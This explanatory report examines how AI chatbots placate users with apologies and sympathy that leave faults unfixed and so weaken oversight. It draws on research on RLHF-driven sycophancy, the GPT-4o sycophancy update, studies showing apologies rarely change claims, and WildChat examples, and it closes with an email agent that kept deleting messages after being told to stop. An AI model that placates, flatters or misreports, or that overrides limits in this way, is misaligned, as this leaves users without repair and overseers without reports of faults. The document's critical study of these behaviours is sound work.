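# Calming and placating language from AI as a threat to oversight

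## What placation is and why complaints matter to oversight

Chatbots and other AI systems that run on large language models (programs that learn from huge amounts of text to write plausible text) make mistakes, and users tell them so. The systems usually reply politely, often with an apology, some acknowledgement of the user's feelings or a promise to do better, but they don't always correct the mistake. Placation is calming language that ends or weakens an objection without anyone fixing or recording the fault behind it. It matters for AI safety as well as customer service because the people who build, deploy and regulate these systems learn of many faults from users, and a user who has been soothed may stop complaining.

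An invented case shows the difference. A customer asks a shop's chatbot how long she has to return a coat. It tells her 60 days, but the shop's limit is 30. She returns the coat on day 40, and the shop refuses to refund her £120. She tells the chatbot that its mistake has cost her the money. It could reply, "I gave you the wrong deadline. It is 30 days. I have passed your case to the returns manager, who can approve a refund, and reported the error so that other customers get the right date." Or it could reply, "I'm so sorry about this. I completely understand how frustrating it must be, and I'll be more careful in future."

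Her message is an objection, which is anything a user says to the AI system that conveys that it is wrong or has done wrong. Pointed questions to which the user already knows the answer count, as do guesses at why the chatbot got the date wrong. An objection becomes a complaint when it reaches someone other than the AI system, such as the shop, the model's developer or a regulator. Escalation means taking the problem past the AI system to a human with the power to act, here the returns manager. Repair is a change that removes the fault or its harm, such as a corrected deadline or a refund.

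Calming language is wording meant to lower a person's anger or distress, whatever else happens. The reply that sends the case to the manager could open with "I'm so sorry" and be just as effective. Whether the purely sympathetic reply placates the customer depends on what she does next. If she closes the window, it has placated her, and she has lost £120 while the chatbot goes on quoting 60 days. If she phones the shop anyway, the reply has failed to placate her. A transcript of the chat alone therefore cannot show whether the reply was placating.

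The definition handles some cases awkwardly. Suppose the shop's software pays her refund automatically and logs nothing. She has her money back, so this is not placation, yet the next customer will still get the wrong date. Or suppose the reply offers only sympathy while the software files an error report in the background. She may feel fobbed off, but the shop now has the information it needs to fix the chatbot.

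Apologies are also easy to mistake for concessions, which are real changes in a system's claims or conduct after an objection. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) compared how models respond to users who disagree with them and found that most replies containing an apology still kept the disputed claim. In *From Apology to Action* (2026), AI agents played strategic games against one another and could apologise and transfer compensation after a bad outcome. Some did both and then defected (chose the uncooperative move). The injured party was another AI agent, so the result bears on what an apology predicts about the system that issues it, but not on how a person would have taken the apology.

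### From the fault to its correction

Oversight is people's ability to notice what an AI system does wrong and to get it corrected or stopped. For a user's bad experience to contribute to it, a good many things have to go right in order:

1. The system commits a fault, such as the wrong deadline.
2. The user notices. The customer did so only because the shop refused her refund; someone who returned a coat on day 20 would never have found out.
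3. The user objects, which takes some effort and some confidence of being right.
4. The AI system replies, with or without a repair.
5. The user decides whether to persist or to drop the matter.
6. The episode leaves a record that somebody can find and recognise as a fault.
7. Someone with the authority to do so corrects the system.

Placating replies influence whether users decide to complain. Cases also drop out at all the other steps in the complaint process, and the losses multiply, so a modest effect on that decision can matter when few objections would have got through anyway.

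Developers need users' help to find faults, partly because there are too many conversations to inspect by hand. OpenAI says ChatGPT has more than 1.2 billion weekly users, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, a Chinese news item of December 2026. If each user held one conversation a week, and each reviewer read one a minute for 40 hours a week, OpenAI would need half a million reviewers. Software can scan far more conversations than people can, and it is probably better at finding some faults. A shop could have a program compare every deadline its chatbot quotes with the written policy, for example. But that works only for faults somebody has thought to look for. In a transcript, "60 days" looks no more suspicious than "30 days". A refused refund exposed the error, and the customer knew about the refusal but the developer did not, because it happened outside the chat.

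Regulators depend on such reports as well. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) drew on consumer complaints when it examined the chatbots of American banks. According to its report, *Chatbots in consumer finance*, all ten of the largest commercial banks used chatbots, and an estimated 37% of the US population had dealt with one in 2022. The bureau concluded from the complaints and a look at the market that the chatbots handled basic inquiries but became less effective as problems grew more complex. The report describes an older generation of chatbots, from when banks were only beginning to move from simple rule-based programs to language models. But whatever the technology, the bureau's method depends on dissatisfied people submitting complaints.

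When they do not, the record may show a success. Intercom, which sells customer-service software, bills its clients for the outcomes that its AI agent Fin achieves. Intercom's *Fin pricing* counts a conversation as a resolution if the customer either confirms that Fin's last answer was satisfactory or "exits the conversation without requesting further assistance". Intercom calls the second case an assumed resolution. Under that rule, if the customer with the coat gave up after the sympathetic reply, her problem would be counted as solved.

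As a safeguard, Intercom deducts a resolution if the customer later reopens the same conversation, according to a post on its user forum, *Does anyone track whether customers come back on a different channel* (2026). The writer was asking about customers who come back by another route. A customer who phones instead, or who never comes back, stays in the count. Many silent customers did get their answer, but the rule alone doesn't show how many did not, because customers who gave up are recorded the same way as satisfied ones.

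### Cooling the mark out

The idea that consolation can protect the party at fault predates chatbots. The sociologist Erving Goffman (1952), in *On Cooling the Mark Out*, took it from the confidence game. The swindlers, who call themselves operators, win the trust of a victim, the "mark", and offer him a stake in a gamble that he believes is fixed in his favour. They let him win a little, persuade him to put in more, and then stage an accident in which he loses it all. Most marks then go home, but some want to call the police or chase the operators. This reaction, known in the trade as a squawk, is bad for business because it harms the operators' standing with future marks and with police they have not yet bribed. So one operator, the cooler, sometimes stays behind to keep the mark's anger "within manageable and sensible proportions". The cooler gives him "instruction in the philosophy of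 taking a loss" but does not return his money.

Goffman explains why this works in terms of the mark's self-image. The mark entered the scheme believing he was shrewd, and the loss proves he was an easy victim. The cooler gives him another way to see himself that lets him accept what happened and keep some dignity.

Most of the essay is about respectable life. Part of the job of a restaurant hostess, a large store's complaint department or a floorwalker (who supervises the sales floor) is to pacify customers. Goffman thought that such organisations need coolers even more than swindlers do, because a shop, unlike a swindler, cannot leave town. One technique is to let the customer talk, because "the full expression of a complaint is likely to weaken it". Another is stalling, in which the operator avoids the mark or keeps alive the hope that the loss has not really occurred. Goffman observed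 that coolers in service jobs also protect themselves from guilt by treating complaints as a symptom of bad temper rather than injury.

Some people refuse to be cooled out. A customer may reject the floorwalker's sympathy and demand the manager, which is escalation in the sense above. Or he may turn "sour", outwardly accepting the loss while withdrawing his goodwill. Goffman adds that associations for minority rights sometimes encourage a member to complain formally, since a test case can be worth more to the association than a pacified member. That remark comes closest to the concern about AI oversight, because the person who complains bears the trouble of it while much of the benefit goes to others who would have met the same fault.

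The essay relies on observation and analogy, and borrows its vocabulary from earlier studies of professional crime. It describes a mechanism to look for but does not measure how often cooling succeeds, and it does not discuss AI. Goffman thought that people find the job of cooling distasteful because they cannot help feeling some guilt in front of an injured person, and a floorwalker who has calmed ten customers about the same faulty kettle may well tell someone about it. A chatbot can send the same soothing reply to ten thousand customers without any employee hearing of the problem, unless its operator has built a way to report it to staff.

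In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman asked how a firm or other organisation finds out that it is getting worse. Its customers or members can leave, which he called exit, or stay and protest, which he called voice. A firm can see exit in its revenue but learns little about the reason, which people who complain can explain. Hirschman also worried that the customers who care most about quality may be the first to leave, depriving the organisation of its most useful critics.

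Something like exit already occurs among users of AI systems. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) examined what ChatGPT users write about sycophancy, a model's tendency to please the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. Some users skipped the pleasantries and read only for the information. Others wrote standing instructions telling the model to challenge them (about 8% of the discussions concerned such prompts), and others compared rival systems and often switched to one. These users had noticed the problem and cared enough to discuss it, but their remedies mostly helped themselves. Someone who privately instructs a model to be blunter improves their own chats without reporting a particular fault to anyone.

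The word "placation" has an established meaning in the study of local democracy. Sherry Arnstein's *A Ladder Of Citizen Participation* (1969) ranks the ways American officials involved poor residents in federal programmes on eight rungs, from manipulation at the bottom to citizen control at the top. At the fifth rung, placation, residents may advise, for instance through a few handpicked seats on a board, but officials keep the right to decide. Arnstein's term concerns power, so an official could placate a committee without using soothing language.

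A case from a lower rung, which Arnstein called therapy, is closer to that of the coat and the chatbot, though far more serious. A father in Pennsylvania took his seriously ill baby to a hospital's emergency clinic, where a young doctor told him to go home and feed the child sugar water. The baby died that afternoon. The father complained to the board of the local Community Action Agency, an anti-poverty body. The board invited him to its child-care sessions for parents and promised that someone would telephone the hospital's director "to see that it never happens again", but it did not investigate the hospital. His objection had become a complaint and had reached people who could have pressed for answers, but it went no further. A complaint that gets past a chatbot to a human may likewise go unresolved.

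### When calming is a service

Calming language is not bad in itself. Some objections are mistaken. If the chatbot had correctly told the customer 30 days and she had misread it, a kind explanation would end her objection and nothing would be lost. Operators have reason to want such objections to end early, because mistaken complaints delay the handling of justified ones. Distressed users may also need calming before they can explain what went wrong or follow the steps to fix it. Goffman's list of coolers includes doctors and priests at a deathbed, where there may be no fault to repair and consolation is the help people need.

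Calming language does harm when an AI system soothes users instead of getting their problems fixed, so a fall in the number of complaints is not in itself evidence of harm. Often nobody can tell during the conversation whether the user is right. An operator can handle that uncertainty with little effort by having the system log the objection and offer a way to reach a human, while still responding kindly.

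Placation also does not require bad faith. Goffman noted that people need consolation even when the operators acted in good faith, and with AI systems the question of motive may have no clear answer. In *Chatbot apologies: Beyond bullshit*, Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz (2025) argue that chatbots routinely produce the linguistic form of an apology but cannot do what apologies do among moral agents, which is to express remorse, take responsibility and repair trust. They quote a chatbot apologising "if my previous response was unclear", a sentence that names no error and would fit any. The AI Weirdness blog post *ChatGPT will apologize for anything* describes a more extreme case, in which ChatGPT was asked to revisit advice it had never given, to hire a giraffe as chief executive of a startup.

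An apology can change a reader's expectations even if it is empty. The same post observes that some people, including journalists, treat a chatbot's apology as a sign that it has reflected on its conduct and will behave differently. This is a failure of trust calibration, the match between a person's trust in a system and the system's reliability. A customer who believes "I'll be more careful in future" has a sensible reason to close the window without complaining, and the next person who asks about returns will also be told that the limit is 60 days.

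## Why language models learn to soothe

A chatbot can placate customers even if nobody designed it to. Developers train language models partly on people's judgements of which replies they prefer, and people tend to prefer replies that are kind to them. If they prefer kind replies whether or not those replies solve their problem, training will make kind replies more common without making the model solve more problems.

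### From raters' choices to a reward

Training usually has three stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of documents. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns to imitate example replies written by people or other models. The last stage is preference training, and its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, raters compare two replies to the same message and choose the better one. A separate program, the reward model, learns to predict those choices by giving each reply a numerical score, called a reward. The developer then adjusts the language model to produce high-scoring replies more often.

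Developers commonly convert choices into rewards with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952. If replies A and B have rewards rA and rB, then

P(B preferred to A) = 1/(1 + exp(−(rB − rA)))

Equal rewards give each reply a 50% chance, and only the difference between the rewards matters.

Take the customer who lost £120 because a shop's chatbot misquoted the returns deadline. When she objects, the chatbot might tersely give her the right deadline and send her case to the returns manager (reply A). Or it might apologise at length and do nothing (reply B). Suppose 60% of raters prefer B. Then

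0.6 = 1/(1 + exp(−(rB − rA))), so rB − rA = ln(0.6/0.4) = ln 1.5 ≈ 0.41

In a hypothetical case where 60% of raters prefer the soothing reply, its reward would be about 0.41 higher than the other reply's. With 55%, the gap would be 0.20. The reward model does not record why raters chose the soothing reply. Some may have liked its tone while others overlooked that it does nothing, and both groups' choices raise its reward.

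A modest reward gap can have a large effect on the finished chatbot. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses an idealised version of preference training, in which the chance of each reply after training is proportional to its chance beforehand multiplied by exp(β × reward). Here β measures how hard the training pushes for reward rather than staying close to the original model. With a reward gap of 0.41, each unit of β multiplies the odds of the soothing reply by 1.5. A chatbot that started out giving each reply half the time would give the soothing one 60% of the time at β = 1, 88% at β = 5 and 98% at β = 10. At β = 10, customers would get the repair only 2% of the time, although two in five raters preferred it.

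Another method is to have the model draft several replies and keep the one with the highest reward. If the same chatbot, whose replies are soothing half the time, drafted four, at least one would be soothing in 94% of cases. A soothing draft would then be kept even if its reward were only slightly higher than the rest.

But training can disfavour soothing replies even when they win most comparisons. Shapira and colleagues show that when optimization is weak, the outcome depends on the average log-odds across pairs of replies, where the log-odds is the logarithm of the votes for the soothing reply divided by the votes against it. Suppose soothing replies take 60% of the votes in nine pairs out of ten, but in the tenth the failure to fix anything is so obvious that 99% of raters reject the soothing reply. The average is 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60, or about −0.09, so training would slightly favour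 replies that fix the problem. Raters can therefore do a good deal to prevent placation when they can see plainly that a reply fixes nothing.

### Judging a reply before its outcome

Raters often cannot see that, because they judge only the conversation itself. In the shop example, they do not know whether the returns manager will ever look at the case, so reply A gets little credit for a referral that works. They also cannot check whether reply B's promise to be more careful will be kept. A customer who clicks a thumbs-up button at the end of the chat cannot judge these things either, because she has not yet phoned the shop.

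*RLHS* (2025) identifies this timing as a possible cause of misbehaviour. If users rate a chatbot before they learn whether its advice served them, training may encourage it to manipulate their expectations of the outcome. The paper proposes simulating what happens next and collecting the rating afterwards, from a person or another language model. In the coat example, a rater might read that the shop refused the refund again the next day. That would probably make the soothing reply less attractive, provided the simulation correctly predicted what the shop would do.

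The timing problem is smaller where someone can check a repair at once, for example by running a corrected program against a set of tests. It also depends on who rates the replies. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that training becomes more sycophantic when the person who wrote the message also rates the replies, because people favour answers that share their misconceptions. The effect could be the opposite when the person's objection is justified, since a customer who has lost £120 has more reason than a hired rater to notice that nobody has offered her the money.

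### What raters reward

Research on sycophancy in language models goes back to at least 2022, when Perez and colleagues found that models tended to echo users' stated views, and that larger models did so more. The usual explanation comes from *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) by Sharma and colleagues. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) reports that Sharma's team found sycophancy in several commercial assistants. In existing preference data, they also found that raters were more likely to choose replies matching the user's views, even after controlling for truthfulness and other qualities. Later work has tried to measure how strongly raters reward agreement and how that affects models in training.

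Shapira and colleagues tested publicly available reward models on factual questions in which the user held a false belief. For each question they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then compared the average rewards. The agreeing replies scored higher on roughly 30 to 40% of the questions, and slightly more often when the user had challenged the language model's answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Picking the highest-scoring of several drafts made the language model more sycophantic on those questions and more truthful on the others.

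Unlike the users in that experiment, the coat customer is right, so a chatbot ought to agree with her. She needs to know whether its agreement will lead to any action, and the experiment did not test whether that affects the scores reward models give.

The best evidence on how much flattery matters compared with substance comes from *The State of HUMAINE*, a report by Prolific, which recruits research participants. People in Britain and the United States talked to two anonymous models about whatever they liked and chose a winner. A language model then scored the conversations for qualities such as sycophancy and how far the user's goal was achieved. Prolific adjusted for the models' general strength and found that, across 49,383 votes on 51 models, a reply one standard deviation more sycophantic than its rival had 1.12 times the odds of winning. The figure for achieving the user's goal was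 1.28. In an otherwise even contest, a reply with that much more sycophancy would win about 53% of the votes, while one that did better on the user's goal by the same margin would win about 56%.

So the 60% in the worked example is probably too high, if placating replies appeal to people about as much as flattering ones do. But the flattery bonus hardly depended on the answer's quality, and training can amplify even a small bonus. At β = 5, odds of 1.12 would turn an even split into 64%. Prolific also found that a developer who pooled all the votes, without separating strong models from weak ones, would measure a sycophancy bonus more than twice its real size. However, newer models were no more sycophantic than older ones, so developers seem able to resist this pressure.

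Sympathy is easier to find in models' replies than placation. *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) compared answers from eight models with human answers to personal questions. The models offered emotional validation 76% of the time, compared with 22% for the humans. Preference datasets also rewarded socially sycophantic replies. But a high rate of validation does not show that the advice was bad. *FIGS* (2026), which introduces another test of sycophancy, points out that this scoring method flags any acknowledgement of feelings, even one that opens a correct and independent reply. It would mark down the shop's chatbot for acknowledging the customer's frustration, even though the chatbot then sent her case to the manager.

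### Training on users' reactions

Hired raters are given guidelines, but developers can also train models on feedback from users, who press a button when they like a reply. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams et al., 2024) examined the dangers of this training, and two companies have since described what happened when they tried it on real users.

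In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta trained a reward model to predict when people would attach a heart emoji to a reply from the Meta AI chatbot, which happens for about one message in a thousand. They then trained three versions of a chatbot, each with a different weight on that prediction. In a live test with at least a million prompts per version, a moderate weight raised the rate of hearts by 9.7% and a heavier one by 28%. The most visible change was a "more positive and bubbly" tone.

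Helpfulness scores fell as training put more weight on hearts. When the researchers set the weight too high, the model began ending its messages with phrases like "Bye! Sending Love!" The program that predicted hearts also tended to give refusals low scores, even when refusing was right. According to Han and colleagues, users often give hearts to close a conversation on a good note, so a heart might come from someone whose problem has been solved or from someone who has given up and is being polite.

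OpenAI had a more public failure with GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. On 24 and 25 April 2025 it released an update that, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The company had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and had also changed the model's memory and data. It believes these changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift.

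OpenAI's usual checks before release did not stop the update. The automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company had no release test for sycophancy and went with the users' response. After two days of monitoring, it changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday 27 April and began restoring the earlier version on Monday. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's earlier and shorter account, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback and said the company would give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

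The company called this an early assessment, and it did not isolate the effect of the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The update also did more than soothe users, since it could fuel their anger. But the episode shows how a developer can end up training against its own warning signal. OpenAI notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, so each one is a brief complaint to the developer. Once a thumbs-down also serves as a penalty in training, a model can reduce the number it receives either by making fewer mistakes or by leaving users less inclined to click.

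### Habits learned before the raters arrive

Most sycophancy may arise before preference training. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) traced sycophancy through the training of three small models whose developers had published the intermediate versions. They used three tests to measure how much the models abandoned correct answers that a user disputed, echoed the user's opinions, and protected the user's self-image. By the end of supervised fine-tuning, each model's score on each test was already at least 92% of its score after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. Emotional validation rose sharply during supervised fine-tuning in all three models.

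This is consistent with the theory. Shapira and colleagues predict that preference training will increase sycophancy where agreement gets a higher reward and reduce it where correction does, so an average over many questions could go either way. Raters may also have influenced the earlier stage indirectly. As Yang and colleagues acknowledge, larger models that had themselves been through preference training wrote much of the data for supervised fine-tuning. Someone trying to prevent placation has reason to check the example replies as well as the ratings, because a model that has imitated thousands of gracious apologies will apologise the same way before any rater has seen its work.

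Imitating warm examples can also make a model less accurate. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations in a warmer style while preserving their meaning. They fine-tuned five models from 2024, including GPT-4o, on the rewritten replies. No raters took part in this training. The researchers tested the original and warm models on general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

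The original models got 4% to 35% of answers wrong, depending on the task. Warmth training raised the error rate by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on general knowledge. The average increase was 7.43 points after statistical adjustment. (The abstract gives a rise of 10 to 30 points, which is more than any of these task averages.) The warm models were also about 40% more likely to affirm users' false beliefs. In the paper's example, a user who feels down suggests that the Earth is flat, and the warm model responds with sympathy and agrees.

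The problem got worse when the researchers added an expression of sadness to a question, with the gap between warm and original models growing from 7.43 to 11.9 points. Anger made no significant difference to the gap. People who object to a mistake are often angry, so the figure for sad users would probably overstate the extra risk in their case. It would be more relevant to someone upset by the consequences of a wrong answer, as the coat customer might well be.

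To check that retraining itself had not caused the damage, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on cold versions of the same replies, which were direct, concise and emotionally neutral. The cold models did about as well as the originals or better, with error rates between 3 points higher and 13 points lower. The warm models still scored normally on standard tests of broad knowledge and mathematics, except for the smallest model on the knowledge test, so a developer relying on these tests could miss the problem. Instructing a model to be warm instead of retraining it had similar but weaker and less consistent effects.

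Warmth and accuracy may still be compatible. The rewritten replies were warm in general, and nobody had selected examples of warm disagreement or of apologies followed by corrections. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that such examples, including skilled therapists' replies, might preserve both, but they did not test this.

### Why people prefer the flattering model

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that people generally like sycophancy. This gives companies less reason to remove it. The 11 models they tested affirmed users' actions 49% more often than human advisers did, on average. On posts from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models still sided with the writer 51% of the time.

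The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined being at fault in a dispute and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic model. Those who got sycophantic replies felt more in the right, and their willingness to make amends was 28% and 21% lower in the imagined disputes and 10% lower in the live conversations. Yet they rated the replies 9 to 15% higher in quality, trusted the model more and said they were more likely to use it again.

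One explanation from Cheng and colleagues is that people value thinking well of themselves, and approval lets them do so without changing anything. Participants also often described the flattering models as "objective", "fair" or "honest", so they may have thought the approval was impartial.

These people were deciding whether to apologise to someone else, whereas a user with a justified objection is owed an apology. Their reduced willingness to make amends is therefore weak evidence about whether that user will complain. Telling the coat customer that she is in the right might even encourage her to phone the shop. The finding that people rate approving replies more highly is easier to apply here, because preference training uses people's ratings.

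One of the experiments also varied whether the reply sounded warm and human or neutral and machine-like. Tone did not significantly change how right participants felt or how willing they were to make amends, but whether the reply took their side did. If that carries over to objections, an apology that concedes the point ("you're right, I gave you the wrong date") could calm people more effectively than general sympathy, even when no refund follows.

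### From approval to placation

Preference training may also reward placation after an AI system's own mistakes, but this is an inference, because none of these studies asked raters to choose between a sympathetic reply that fixes nothing and a curt one that fixes the fault. In its favor, the flattery bonus in Prolific's data was nearly independent of substance, and raters often have to judge a reply before they can tell whether a repair has worked. However, substance counted for more than flattery in the same data, and a rater who has just caught a mistake is likely to look for the correction and may rate a reply much lower without it.

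A reply can be both kind and useful. One that apologises and also sends the case to the returns manager should be rated above both replies in the worked example, and preference training would then favour repair and sympathy together. The danger is greatest when the chatbot cannot fix anything because the shop has not connected it to the refund system or given it a way to contact staff. Every reply it can draft then leaves the fault in place, so raters can only choose between wordings.

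The chatbot could still be honest by saying that it cannot arrange a refund and giving the customer the manager's number. But there are signs that such candour makes people less likely to vote for a reply. In Prolific's data, replies that expressed uncertainty appropriately did slightly worse than overconfident ones, and the program that Han and colleagues trained to predict hearts gave lower scores to justified refusals. A chatbot trained on such preferences might learn to promise that it will look into the matter when it has no way to do so.

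## Apologies and promises that leave the fault in place

When a user objects to something a chatbot has said, the chatbot can change its tone, its claim or both. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* measured these changes separately in 32,340 replies from 14 models.

The researchers started with 210 questions about health, law, finance, politics, religion, science and history. A third asked for a fact, a third for an explanation and a third for advice. After a model answered each question, a scripted user objected in one of six ways: the claim was false, it lacked evidence, the model's reasoning was poor, experts disagreed, the model was unqualified to give advice, or its advice could do harm. Each objection had a mild, a medium and a strong wording. Some objections didn't fit some questions. For example, a user would have no reason to call a model unqualified to give advice when it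 had only given a date. The researchers therefore used three types of objection for each fact or explanation question and five for each advice question, which made 2,310 scenarios per model.

Another language model, Llama 3.3 70B, acted as judge and labelled every reply on four layers:

- what happened to the claim (kept, softened, dropped or replaced);
- whose authority the reply relied on (the model's own, an outside expert's or the user's);
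- how it treated the user (validating, neutral or resisting);
- what support it offered (bare assertion, reasoning, a vague appeal to authority or a named source).

The judge also noted whether the reply contained an explicit apology.

The models validated the user in 85% of replies and pushed back in only 2.3%, yet kept their original claim in 65%. They softened it in 18.4%, dropped it in 15.1% and replaced it with a different claim in 1.5%. In one exchange, the user doubted that the Berlin Wall fell in 1989. The model answered "You are right!", repeated the 1989 date and added "My apologies for the error."

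### How little an apology tells the user

About a third of the replies (32.7%) contained an apology. Of these, 58.7% kept the claim, compared with 68.1% of the replies without one. Out of 1,000 typical replies, that gives:

| | Kept the claim | Changed the claim | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| With an apology | 192 | 135 | 327 |
| Without an apology | 458 | 215 | 673 |

The odds that a model kept its claim were 0.587/0.413 ≈ 1.42 when it apologised and 0.681/0.319 ≈ 2.13 when it did not, which gives an odds ratio of about 0.67 (the paper gives 0.66). A ratio of 1 would mean that apologies and changes of claim were unrelated, so an apology is weak evidence that the claim changed. Models changed their claims 35% of the time overall and 41% of the time when they apologised. A user who took every apology for a retraction would be wrong 59% of the time. Most of the changes, 215 out of 350, came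 without an apology.

The model apologized after 22.5% of mild objections, 33.1% of medium ones and 42.4% of strong ones. It did not become correspondingly more likely to change its claims as the objections grew harsher.

Models differed widely from these averages. When Qwen 2.5 72B, Mistral 7B and Grok 4.1 apologised, they kept the claim more than 85% of the time. Claude Haiku 4.5, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B weakened or dropped it in most of their apologies. The share of replies that dropped the claim altogether ranged from 0.8% for GPT-5.2 to 40% for DeepSeek 7B. These differences did not follow the models' size or ability, and the researchers attributed them to training choices. A user who has learned what an apology means from one chatbot could easily misread an apology from another.

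The models also ended arguments by deferring to an outside expert or source. They did this in 57% of replies about health advice and 49% of those about legal advice, compared with 6% of replies to fact questions in general. Referring someone with frequent migraines to a doctor is often right, but it isn't escalation, because the doctor has no power over the chatbot and will probably never hear what it said.

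These percentages depend on the judge's accuracy. A human expert labelled 320 of the replies, and the judge agreed with the expert 97% of the time about apologies but only 71% of the time about what had happened to the claim. Cohen's kappa, where 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement, was 0.94 for apologies and 0.52 for claims. People also found the claims hard to label, and two experts agreed on just 69% of a sample of 100. The main difficulty was telling a softened claim from a kept one. If softened claims count as kept, kappa rises to 0.67, and the share of replies that kept the claim rises from 65% to 83%. The apology rate is therefore reliable, but the share of apologies that left the claim untouched could be noticeably too high or too low.

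The more serious limit is that the scripted user objected whether or not the model was wrong. The researchers had two other language models check the first answers to the fact questions, and about 96% were correct, so keeping the claim was usually right. The only fault in the Berlin Wall reply was that it pretended there had been an error. The explanation and advice questions, which made up almost three-quarters of the scenarios, were not checked this way. The study shows that a model can apologise without conceding, but it doesn't show that apologies hide errors. That would require looking separately at the justified objections, and only about 40 of the 980 first answers to fact questions were wrong.

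### Apologising and dropping a correct answer

Earlier researchers worried more about models that gave in when challenged. In the FlipFlop experiment (2024), Laban and colleagues let models answer a question and then asked something like "Are you sure?" The models reversed their answers about 46% of the time, and their accuracy fell by 17% on average. Those models are several generations old. The lower rates of abandoned claims in the 2026 study suggest that newer ones give in less often, but the two tests differ too much for a direct comparison.

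Erdal (2025), in *I thought having a robot would make my life easier mister*, recounts a small demonstration in which the researchers Pütz and Esposito asked a chatbot whether 9791 is a prime number. It said no. When asked whether it was sure, it apologised, said it had reevaluated, and declared the number prime, which is correct. When asked again whether it was sure, it apologised again and went back to its first answer. The two apologies were equally gracious, so a reader who didn't already know the answer could not have used them to decide which reply to believe.

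When a user mistakenly objects to a correct answer, a model that apologises and drops the answer can be worse for oversight than one that apologises and keeps it. Giving in introduces an error, and the user, now satisfied, has no reason to complain about it.

### What real users say, and what they get back

Scripted objections show what models do, but not how people respond to the apology. Erdal's master's thesis at Radboud University in the Netherlands examined real exchanges from WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations that people had with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 between April 2023 and April 2024. The users had agreed to be recorded. Erdal found 24 conversations in which a user kept objecting to an obvious error over several turns, and analysed six of them line by line.

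The users objected in four main ways. They used their own knowledge to contradict the chatbot, tested it with questions they already knew the answers to, offered a theory of what had gone wrong and asked the chatbot to confirm it, or told it outright that they were unhappy. Erdal calls this last kind direct complaints, but they were still just objections, because users sent them only to the chatbot.

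One of these users wanted the driver page for an Acer laptop. The chatbot supplied a link to a page that did not exist. "I think that link is wrong," the user wrote, and got an apology with another dead link. The user suggested trying Acer's Japanese site, and got another apology and a third dead link. Then the user gave up: "I thought having a robot would make my life easier mister." The chatbot apologised again, said the link "may have changed since I last checked", said it understood what the user wanted and promised to do its best with any future questions, but offered no further link. It had never checked any of the links, because it had no way to open them and was only producing addresses that looked plausible.

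The user did not respond to the explanation, and the conversation continued for another 30 turns on other subjects. This looks very much like placation, because the user stopped objecting while the fault remained. But the user had already said, before the last apology, that they would find the page themselves, so they may have dropped the matter simply because they were tired of it.

Another user asked for a paragraph on *Nancy B. v. Hôtel-Dieu de Québec*, a Canadian case in which a lucid woman won the right to have her respirator disconnected. The chatbot described a 17-year-old whose parents refused blood transfusions on religious grounds. When the user wrote that the case was about the right to withdraw medical care, the chatbot apologised, agreed, and described a woman in a persistent vegetative state whose husband and parents disagreed. The user replied that the patient had made the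 choice herself. The chatbot thanked the user for the clarification, apologised, agreed again, and wrote that she was in a coma and unable to decide.

Unlike the Berlin Wall reply, these replies made real concessions by changing the claim each time, but each new version was wrong too. The user finally pasted in 175 words from a reliable account, and the chatbot paraphrased them. When an old mistake about the family reappeared, the user didn't call it an error but asked for a version that left the family out. The chatbot complied without apologising.

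Erdal argues from cases like these that the chatbot takes its cue from the user in how it shows responsibility, and calls this "performative accountability". The chatbot apologizes when the user treats an error as misconduct and revises its answer when the user treats it as a draft. Six conversations are too few to show how common this is, and they used early models without web access. In the Nancy B. conversation, the user did better by supplying the facts than by objecting.

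### Agents that apologised for damage

AI agents carry out tasks by operating email accounts, databases and other software, so their mistakes can do damage that outlasts the conversation, whereas a chatbot that gets a court case wrong leaves the reader with an inaccurate paragraph. Three much-discussed cases show what agents wrote after doing damage and who fixed it.

In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, connected OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to her email. She told it to suggest what to archive or delete but not to act until she said so. This had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, in which the software condenses the older part of a conversation to fit the limit on how much text the model can process at once. By her account, the condensed version lost her instruction. Willison (2026)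 describes a screenshot in which she wrote "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW" within three minutes while the agent kept deleting. She ran to the computer that hosted it and shut down its processes.

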